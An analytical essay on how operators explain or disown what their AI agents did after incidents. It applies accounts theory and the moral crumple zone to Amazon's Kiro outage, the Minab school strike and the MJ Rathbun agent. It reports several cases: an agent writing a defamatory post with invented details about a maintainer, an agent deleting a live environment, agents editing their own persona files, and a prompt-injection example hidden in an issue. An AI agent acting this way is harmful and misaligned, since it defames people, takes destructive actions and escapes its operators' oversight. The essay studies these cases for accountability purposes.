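# How operators explain and disown what their AI agents did after an incident

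## Agents, operators and the accounts given after an incident

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and access to other systems, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. People use agents to write code, handle email, look after servers and post online. Some agents have deleted data, attacked people's reputations and broken into computer systems. After such an incident, the operator, the person or organisation that set the agent running, usually tells the public what happened. Sociologists call this kind of explanation an account.

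Operators make the same few claims when they explain an incident: the agent decided by itself, it ignored an order to stop, its output was correct anyway, or a user made the mistake. Each is an attribution move, a recurring claim that assigns responsibility to someone or something, or removes it. Whether the claim is true in a particular case depends on how the agent works and who set up which part of it.

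### The parts of an agent and who chooses them

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an agent as pursuing a goal and directing its own process and use of tools, with little human input. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after it answers. An agent works in rounds. Software sends the model a long text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model returns more text, which may include a request to run a command or send an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes configuration in its definition, which covers everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside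 itself.

OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own machines, is a useful example because most of its settings are in plain text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live laboratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. The paper's description of the set-up shows where the choices are made.

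A model's developer trains it, which sets its general dispositions, including what it tends to refuse. The operator chooses which model to use. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in a handful of files. On first launch, it takes the user through a short dialogue to name the agent, give it a personality and record some facts about the user, and it saves the answers in these files. One of them is a persona file, which describes the agent's identity and how it should behave. The harness gives the files to the model on every turn. Their contents are mostly the operator's choice, but the agents in the study could edit all of them, including their own operating instructions. A hostile line in a persona file may therefore have been written by the operator or left over from an earlier session. The text of the file won't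 show which, but in either case the operator left the file open to editing.

In this design, the agent's memory is also stored in files. It has a curated long-term file, daily logs and a tool for searching them. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the harness summarises it, a step called context compaction. OpenClaw first prompts the agent to save anything important. Anything the agent does not save can be lost, including an instruction that the operator typed into the chat but never wrote to a file. Three parties contribute to such a loss. The harness maker designed the compaction, the operator chose where to put the instruction, and the developer trained the model that selected what to save.

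An agent acts on the world through tools such as a browser, an email client or a command line. Third parties write many of these tools, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty papers on agent security, treats openness to them as a defining property of the systems it covers. Public registries hold tens of thousands of tool servers built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A tampered tool description can be enough to steer an agent into unsafe behaviour. The tool maker's choices therefore matter too, even when the operator doesn't know who made the tool.

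Credentials are the passwords, keys and logins an agent holds. Together with its tools, they determine its permissions, meaning what it can do regardless of its instructions. An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach every local file, credential and service. Shapira and colleagues instead ran theirs on isolated virtual machines, so that owners could grant access one service at a time. They gave the agents an unrestricted command line inside those machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Operators can choose an agent's permissions, but those who never change the settings in effect leave that choice to the harness maker.

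Scheduled tasks let an agent act when nobody has sent it a message. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", which by default wakes the agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, and it has timed jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning. A person wrote the checklist or schedule, or let the agent write it. In the study, humans initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. The scheduling was also buggy, which may explain part of this result, and the models date from early 2026. Still, the finding is a reason to ask who initiated an action before accepting a claim that nobody did.

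An agent also encounters people and texts while it runs. A user may give it a task without controlling its configuration, and a stranger may email it. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to summarise the open issues on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords, send the contents to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own privileges, so each step goes through as an ordinary local action, and the logs show a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

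A stranger wrote the malicious text, the model followed it, the harness maker built nothing to keep retrieved text from acting as a command, and the developer had granted the access. An account that includes only one of these facts is accurate but badly incomplete. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly states that behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a well-trained model does not make up for a tool with too much access.

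### Who counts as the operator

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, gives it instructions and access, and can stop it. Shapira and colleagues call this party the owner. Some AI companies use "operator" more narrowly, for business customers who build products on their models, and call the people who type into those products users. The wider sense is more useful for incidents because AI companies run agents too. A company that tests its own agent on its own computers makes both the model developer's and the operator's choices, so it has fewer others to blame. A hobbyist running an agent is both operator and user, but had no say in how the model was trained.

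### Excuses and justifications

The vocabulary for sorting accounts is much older than AI agents. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". The behaviour can be the speaker's own or somebody else's, so the definition fits an operator explaining what an agent did.

Scott and Lyman's "Accounts" (1968) divides accounts into excuses and justifications. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. In the paper's example, a soldier who has killed is making an excuse if he says he was under orders, and a justification if he says the dead were enemies who deserved it.

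Three kinds of excuse matter for agents. The first is accident. The second is what Scott and Lyman, using a term from legal philosophy, call defeasibility, in which the speaker claims to have lacked some knowledge, not to have intended the result, or not to have acted freely. The third is scapegoating, in which the speaker presents their own conduct as a response to someone else's. All three have weak points. The plea of accident works because accidents are rare for any one person, so it becomes less convincing with repetition. A bare denial of intent tends to fail when anyone could have foreseen the result, which is a problem for an operator who wrote an aggressive persona file, granted broad permissions and then professes surprise.

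Justifications include saying that nobody was really hurt, that the victim deserved it, that the critics have done worse, or that the act served people the speaker owed loyalty to.

An audience may accept an account whether or not it is true. Scott and Lyman traced acceptance to shared background expectations, or what "everyone knows". Someone who blames a low mood on "family problems" will usually hear no further questions, and can use the phrase to avoid them without believing it. Agents are new enough that the public has few settled expectations about them. This probably helps operators for now, since listeners who do not know what agents ordinarily do have little basis for disputing a claim that one acted on its own. Accounts are harder to accept when the harm is serious. An excuse that is accepted for the drowning of a pet turtle will not be accepted for the drowning of a baby, and *An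 Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence* reports that accounts affect punishment less for serious offences than for minor ones.

Companies have their own professional literature on this, crisis communication research. Coombs (2008), in *Conceptualizing Crisis Communication*, starts from the observation that people look for causes when something goes wrong, and that the more control they think an organisation had, the greater the threat to its reputation. His situational crisis communication theory groups responses accordingly. An organisation can deny any connection with the event, diminish it with excuses or justifications (arguing that it had little control or that the damage was small), or rebuild through apology or compensation. It can also bolster any of these responses by recalling its past good conduct. The theory holds that people blame an organisation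 much less for an accident caused by technical failure than for one caused by human error, which gives a company a motive to describe an accident as a technical failure. Denial is particularly risky because someone may later establish that the organisation was responsible, and Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, objected that research on the strategy had to consider this possibility. According to *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024), denial is then guaranteed to backfire, which is probably too strong given how mixed the evidence on individual strategies is. Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, note that the usual models do not fully specify how people assign responsibility when causation and control are spread over an AI system, its developer, a deployer,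 a vendor and a user.

### Five attribution moves

Five moves recur in public accounts of agent incidents. The classification in the table applies Scott and Lyman's distinction to them.

| Move | What it asserts | Excuse or justification | Where responsibility goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided" | No person directed the act | Excuse: the operator did not intend it or know of it | To the agent, and by implication to the model's developer |
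| "I told it to stop" | The operator forbade the act or ordered a halt, and the agent carried on | Excuse: the operator lacked control | To the agent, its developer or the harness maker |
| "It was right on the merits" | What the agent produced was true, useful or deserved | Justification | Nowhere, since the speaker denies any wrong |
| "It was user error" | The system worked, and a person misused or misconfigured it | Excuse by blaming another, unless the speaker is that user | To a user or an employee |
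| Letting the agent apologise | The agent's own text admits the fault and gives a reason for it | Excuse, in the form of a confession | To the agent |

An apology normally accepts responsibility, and Coombs lists it on that side, but an operator who publishes one generated by a model, as in the last row, has not accepted any. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) studied cases in which one person supplies the explanation for another's conduct, an older parallel to the way such texts are produced. A game warden tells a hunter with an untagged deer that he has to "remember" to tag it first thing, and the hunter then explains that he had not thought about the tag. An operator who asks an agent why it ignored the rules likewise supplies part of the answer in the question.

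Calling an incident "user error" can be fair, but it can also put the blame on a person who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern the moral crumple zone.

Speakers also combine moves, sometimes inconsistently. "Nobody told it to write that, and what it wrote was accurate" joins an excuse to a justification. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong and a justification denies it, so a speaker can consistently offer both only if the second is a fallback in case the listener rejects the first.

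An operator's choice of words can partly settle who seems responsible before anyone examines the facts. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that words such as "memory", "values" and "learning" carry assumptions about a continuous person with an inner life. Their example is Microsoft's 2023 statement that long conversations could make its Bing chatbot "confused". They concede that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering. Still, "the model became confused" does seem to direct attention to the model, while "we released a system whose output degrades in long conversations" directs it to the company. Shapira and colleagues also write that an agent "decided" something, but they state that this is shorthand for observable behaviour and implies no intent. An operator that uses the word to excuse itself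 has to mean more than that, because a description of the agent's behaviour does not excuse the operator.

Each of these accounts serves the person who gives it, but each can also be true. Compaction can erase an order to stop, and a user can give an agent administrator rights against clear advice. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) holds that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility and warns that "autonomous decision-making" becomes a defence for the institutions behind them. But it objects to dismissing all blame of AI as scapegoating. A complaint like "I couldn't change what it decided" may be accurate evidence that a design took authority away from people who should have kept it.

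A speaker's motive is a reason to check their account, but it is weak evidence of whether the account is accurate. Killoran and Park observe that courts ask which people made which decisions, and under what obligations, rather than whether the AI is responsible. For an agent, those questions have definite answers: who wrote the line in the persona file, who issued the credential, who set the schedule, and whether the order to stop was still in the model's input when it acted.

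## Blaming the nearest person: the moral crumple zone and "user error"

When a company attributes an incident to user error, an outsider can test the claim by asking what the user was able to see and do. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to skip this step when a machine is involved. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can instead protect the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame. Elish calls this human the operator, meaning the person at the controls, such as a pilot, and not the organisation that owns the machine. She allows that the pattern can arise by accident as well as by design.

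### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position. The control-room staff also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

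The staff made mistakes that mattered, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money, and the plant's designers had left out readings that the control room needed.

Early news coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. A later wire story mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also stated early in its report that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

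Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, which stalled the aircraft. The Airbus controls let only one pilot fly at a time and gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

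French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the crew received and their training, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN reported only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also points out that American aviation rules put much of the blame on the pilot before any accident happens. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and federal regulations make the pilot in command the final authority on the flight. If the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can be faulted. Yet decades of research have found that people are bad at taking over suddenly from automation, and that their skills fade when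 they rely on it.

The nearest person does not always get the blame for an accident with automation. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, delivered six massive overdoses in the 1980s when a technician rapidly typed a wrong series of commands, but the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software and its manufacturer. The machine had also clearly failed to do what its makers intended, and the technicians had no sign of this except patients' reports of pain. The nearest person seems most likely to be blamed soon after a highly visible accident, when the public knows little beyond who was at the controls. Elish chose her cases because they fit the pattern, so they are good evidence that it exists and of how it works, but not of how common it is.

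### The responsibility gap and the start button

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap that arises because a learning machine can behave in ways that its makers did not write and its owner could not predict. Blaming anyone for that behavior would seem unjust because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). Elish's concern is that somebody gets blamed despite this lack of control.

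Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap is real. According to Calderonio's survey of the debate, Robert Sparrow and Mark Coeckelbergh think it exists, Sven Nyholm thinks it exists but can be closed, and Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs think it does not exist.

Calderonio argues from the example of an automated car factory where a person's only job is to press a button at the start of each production cycle. If the factory builds the car as planned, that person is responsible for the result, since there would have been no car without the button. If a part is missing and the robots improvise a substitute instead of halting, the finished car differs from its design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because their program allowed for adaptation from the beginning. But he also thinks it may be too much to hold the person at the button responsible for the whole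 outcome, which that person could neither foresee nor control.

A good reply to this, at least for agents, is that someone who starts a machine knowing that it improvises has accepted the risk that it will improvise badly. Others can blame them for that choice even if nobody could have predicted the particular result. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which child it would bite. Agents are useful largely because they find their own route to a goal, so an operator can rarely claim to be surprised that one improvised.

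The reply only works if the person knew or should have known about the risk, and had a real choice about whether to start the agent. An employee whose manager insists on the tool has less choice than the manager. The reply also justifies blame for taking a risk, which may be less than the blame for everything that followed. In many companies, the person who starts an agent is not the person who decided what it could access.

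### How agents allow two opposite errors

After an incident involving an AI agent, people can blame someone who had little control over it, or blame the agent even though someone had a lot of control.

Approval prompts make it easy to blame someone with little control. When a person clicks to approve an agent's command, the company can later say that a human authorised it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that such arrangements often serve as liability shields. They write that for an approval to count as oversight, the person needs to know why the agent proposes the action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible. The person also needs enough time to think, and the system must enforce a refusal. Shared credentials have a similar effect because the records may not distinguish an agent's commands from those of the engineer whose login it uses.

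Operators make the opposite error when they describe what the agent did and leave out how they set it up. "It deleted the database by itself" can be true even if the agent's owner gave it the database password and switched off the confirmation prompts the day before. The speaker's position usually predicts which error they will make, since a company that sells an agent has a motive to blame its users and a user has a motive to blame the agent.

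Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, distrust any account that stops at one human error. They draw on safety science, the study of disasters in complex systems, where researchers look for several contributing causes and generally assume that the people involved made the best judgments they could with the information they had. In their view, many current approaches to AI safety, such as filters and monitoring after release, end up passing responsibility to front-line developers and end users.

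### When "user error" is correct

Users do make errors, though. Someone who reads a warning that a command will erase live data, has plenty of time to consider it, and approves the command to save a few minutes has made a mistake and should not be called a crumple zone. Engineers who want to prevent another accident are sensible to assume good faith, but that assumption cannot settle who was at fault.

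This user had the combination of knowledge, time and power to intervene that the staff at Three Mile Island lacked. Knowledge means that the person knew, or could easily have found out, what the agent was able to do and what it was about to do. Time means that the person could have acted on that knowledge before the harm occurred. Power means that the person could have stopped the agent or narrowed its access without fear of punishment. If the person had all three at once, "user error" is a fair description. If any was missing, the investigator should ask who could have provided it.

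Whether someone could have prevented an accident depends on which moment one considers. Agents work fast, and once one has issued a destructive command, there may be no time for anyone to step in. But whoever set the agent's permissions may have had weeks to think about them. A person can therefore be unable to stop the accident as it happens and still be to blame for an earlier choice. This is a practical reply to the start button problem.

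The test can also divide the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, as Elish recounts, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Volvo, which made the car, had equipped it with automatic braking that would probably have stopped it, but the braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver could have fixed neither problem. There were also concerns that she had been streaming a programme on her phone. If she was, she wasted time that she did have. She would then be partly at fault, but that would not reduce Uber's fault.

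### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that shows customers what they are spending. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

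Amazon answered that this was "user error, not AI error". It publicly identified the error as a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and added that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that users configure which actions Kiro may take and that Kiro asks for authorisation first by default. Amazon also stressed that the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. In Scott and Lyman's terms, Amazon was adding a justification (little harm done) to its excuse.

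Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer who used it and owned the system it deleted, so in an ordinary sense the user error was an Amazon error. Blaming the user still protects the product. Amazon sells its agentic tools to its cloud customers, and GeekWire observed that this made any story about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome.

If the reports are right, the engineer had a good deal of power. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require, and that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If the engineer knowingly went without that approval, Amazon's description is fair but incomplete.

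Much less is public about what the engineer knew. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but did not say whose expectation it meant, who had set up the role or whether the engineer knew its scope. An engineer who had inherited the role from a colleague would be in roughly the same position as the Three Mile Island staff with their closed valve. Amazon also did not say whether Kiro displayed a prompt in this case or how long anyone had to react.

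Amazon itself made some of the relevant choices. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that it had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This does not prove that Amazon was negligent not to require it earlier, but no individual engineer could have made it a company-wide rule.

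Medsker and Virmani overstate the case when they treat it as a clear crumple zone, in which Amazon blamed a human for a failure "that no human could have prevented". Someone gave the agent its permissions and someone let it proceed without a second approval, and either could have prevented the deletion. A better criticism is that an incident can be both "user error" and "AI error". Broad permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion to resolve an issue, which Kiro's customers may also want to know.

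There is also a dispute about whether this was the only such incident. The Financial Times reported two outages and quoted Amazon as saying the other had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing which part of the company had the second incident, but a casual reader could easily have taken the denial to mean that there had been only one.

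Amazon blamed user error again in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But in the same statement, Amazon described an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which is hard to reconcile with "unrelated to AI". A human may still bear more of the blame here than in the Kiro outage, because the engineer took the final step and presumably could have checked the advice first.

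Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The deletion could have been an honest correction or an attempt to protect the product, and the news reports don't include enough information to tell which.

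### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The site had gone through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and come out as a recommended target for the first day. Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, though The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. People launched the missiles, and Maven was not an agent acting alone, but its suppliers had to answer the same question about blame that operators of AI agents face.

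Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. This may well be true, but it is not very informative, since a commander can satisfy such a policy by studying a target for a day or by glancing at it for ten seconds. Someone who does not know how the military used the model is also unlikely to know how much of the judgment was left to the human.

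Whoever approved the target had the formal power to refuse it. The Decoder, an AI news site, explains that under US doctrine commanders decide whether to strike, and that checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is optional. But American databases still listed the compound as a military site, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017 and the school appeared on Google Maps. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Even Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* acknowledged that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Reviewers also had little time, since Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

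On this evidence, the person closest to the strike may have had much less control than "a human makes the final decision" suggests, and other people had far more. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and the resulting pace left less time for further confirmation. The Defense Department's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

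Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. This explanation shifts some of the blame to the software. The officials are unnamed and were describing their own institution's failure, so their account needs checking as much as Palantir's denial does. Training materials and contracts would help show whether the expectation was reasonable. Two people familiar with the contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so such a check was feasible, but whether Palantir should have provided it earlier depends on what it had promised.

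EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He said this in late October 2026, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot establish what that person saw in Maven or how long they had to question it.

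## "The agent decided": claims that nobody directed the act

An operator who says "the agent decided" blames no human, unlike one who blames a user. The phrase is vaguer than it sounds, because the operator may be claiming up to four things: that they did not order the act, did not review it, did not foresee it, and could not have prevented it.

These claims need different evidence. Complete records of what the operator typed and read would show whether they ordered the act or looked at it beforehand. Foresight is harder to establish, because "I did not foresee it" describes a state of mind. It also excuses very little, since someone who never thinks about risks will foresee nothing. A better test is whether a reasonably careful person with the same set-up would have expected that kind of harm. Whether the operator could have prevented the harm also depends, as with user error, on what they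 could have done when setting the agent up.

The first two claims can be true while the last two are false. Suppose a shop owner sets an agent to answer complaints overnight, tells it never to grant a refund and gives it no way to ask for help. One night it accuses a customer of fraud. The owner was asleep and neither ordered the accusation nor read it before it was sent. But the instructions made such an accusation likely, and the owner could have had the agent hold its replies until morning. If an operator could have reviewed an act, saying that they didn't is closer to an admission of fault, though operators tend to offer it as a sign of innocence.

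### The pull request and the attack

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent whose operator stayed anonymous. On 10 February 2026, the agent submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. A copy of the page on Longterm Wiki (2026) shows that the agent offered to replace one numerical function with faster equivalents. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent's account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, was ten days old.

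Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of four posts on the affair, he called the closure routine and explained that matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and claimed he had closed the pull request because he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work. The agent had searched his coding history and the wider internet for material, and it presented some invented details as fact. Willison (2026) recorded that it also linked to the post in the pull request's discussion thread, addressing Shambaugh by his username. A second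 post drew lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology.

### What the operator admitted and denied

The operator came forward about six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduced much of their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. They had it create scheduled tasks for checking mentions, finding projects and responding to issues, and left it to manage those tasks itself. They also told it to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

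The operator said they supervised the agent minimally and sent it "five to ten word replies". When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they said they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its attack on Shambaugh, they told it to act more professionally. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

In Shambaugh's copy of the statement, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that is a confession, but the operator very probably meant "did not". The clause comes between denials of ordering the attack and of reviewing it, "or how to respond" is more natural after a negative, and the operator's reported messages left the reply up to the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also took the operator to be denying any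 part in starting the post. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) has identical wording, but it reproduces Shambaugh's post and so is not an independent check. A comparison with the original statement would show whether the operator dropped the word, as their other slips might suggest, or Shambaugh lost it in copying. Until someone makes that comparison, nobody should quote the sentence as an admission or silently correct it.

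Even with the "not" restored, the statement supports the first two claims better than the others. "You respond, dont ask me" is a reply to an agent that was asking its operator questions, as the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study often did. Those questions gave Rathbun's operator a chance to look at what came next, but the operator told the agent to stop asking. A contributor to a forum run by the security company Sysdig, in *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, summed up the statement as "it wasn't me, I just unleashed the agent without supervision". Both halves may well be true, but unleashing the agent without supervision was the operator's own conduct.

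The operator called the project a "social experiment". This is partly a justification, since it suggests that the agent served a worthwhile purpose, but it also weakens any claim of surprise, because people run experiments when they do not know what will happen. The matplotlib maintainers had not agreed to take part. To protect themselves, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data away from it, so they evidently thought it might do something unwelcome. The worst outcome they described for other people was that maintainers would have to close a request and block the account.

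The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. This made each provider less likely to notice a problem. The switching also makes "the agent decided" harder to interpret, because the statement does not identify which model produced the attack.

### Six more days, and a deleted machine

The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. Whatever they failed to foresee on 10 February, they knew about the attack once the agent reported the backlash, and they had the time and power to switch the agent off. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it. In the operator's favour, the agent launched no further attacks during that time. But it kept submitting code to other projects, and the attack post stayed up even after the agent apologised for it.

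The operator's own apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm in public at some length.

According to a closing notice, the agent would cease activity on 17 February and the operator would permanently delete its virtual machine, leaving its internal structure unrecoverable. Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. Before anyone came forward, he had also asked for the history of the persona file. The operator could have shut the agent down without deleting the machine, which held the agent's memory and daily logs and was probably the best evidence for the operator's claim not to have ordered the attack. The operator may have wanted privacy, since the files might have been identifying. But if the operator was telling the truth about those short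 messages, deleting the machine gave up the easiest way to prove it.

### Who wrote the persona file

The operator published a copy of the persona file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. It opens with a statement that the agent is important and "a scientific programming God". Other lines are instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and support free speech. The passage most relevant to a rejected contribution is "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The file's one rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game".

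Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. Another writer he quotes called it "a very tame configuration" and noted that nothing in it told the agent to be malicious. Its rule against being an asshole even forbids something like the attack, but only in general terms, and a model can easily produce an attack framed as standing up to discrimination.

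The file looks less mild when compared with OpenClaw's own templates. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, in a version from 11 February 2026, lists six sections in the official template, including one for boundaries. Rathbun's file has only the one rule and no boundaries section. By May, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* included the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Another version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, urges care with emails, tweets and "anything public". These lines show that OpenClaw's developers came to see unrequested public posts as a risk, but they don't prove that someone deleted a warning, because the template may have been worded differently when the operator installed the software. A separate OpenClaw guide warns that "personality is not permission to be sloppy" and advises users whose agents reply in public to make sure the tone is suitable.

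The operator said they did not know when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had entered the file or changed. They suggested that the agent's configuration had drifted after they connected it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This is plausible, because an OpenClaw agent that installs Moltbook's software fetches an instruction file from the site's server every thirty minutes and follows it, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site. Such an agent also reads other agents' posts there, and this one could then have edited its persona file. But the instructions the study quotes are about taking part ("be the friend who shows up"), and would not by themselves produce a line about the US constitution.

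The spelling errors also suggest that drift isn't the full explanation. The free speech line refers to the "1st ammendment", and the opening has "Your a" for "You're a". Language models rarely make such mistakes unprompted, and Shambaugh thought both lines sounded distinctly human. The operator claimed not to know where one of them came from. A model could have copied the error from somewhere, and other parts of the file do read like AI writing, so Shambaugh concluded that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited and added others.

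Even if the agent wrote every hostile line, the operator had connected it to Moltbook, and the file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. If the agent followed that instruction, the operator heard about the changes. Otherwise, drift may explain why the operator did not know what the file contained, but they could easily have found out by reading it, since it is about a page long.

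### Shambaugh's forensics and odds

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh used public data to try to work out whether a human had been steering the agent. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack post appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

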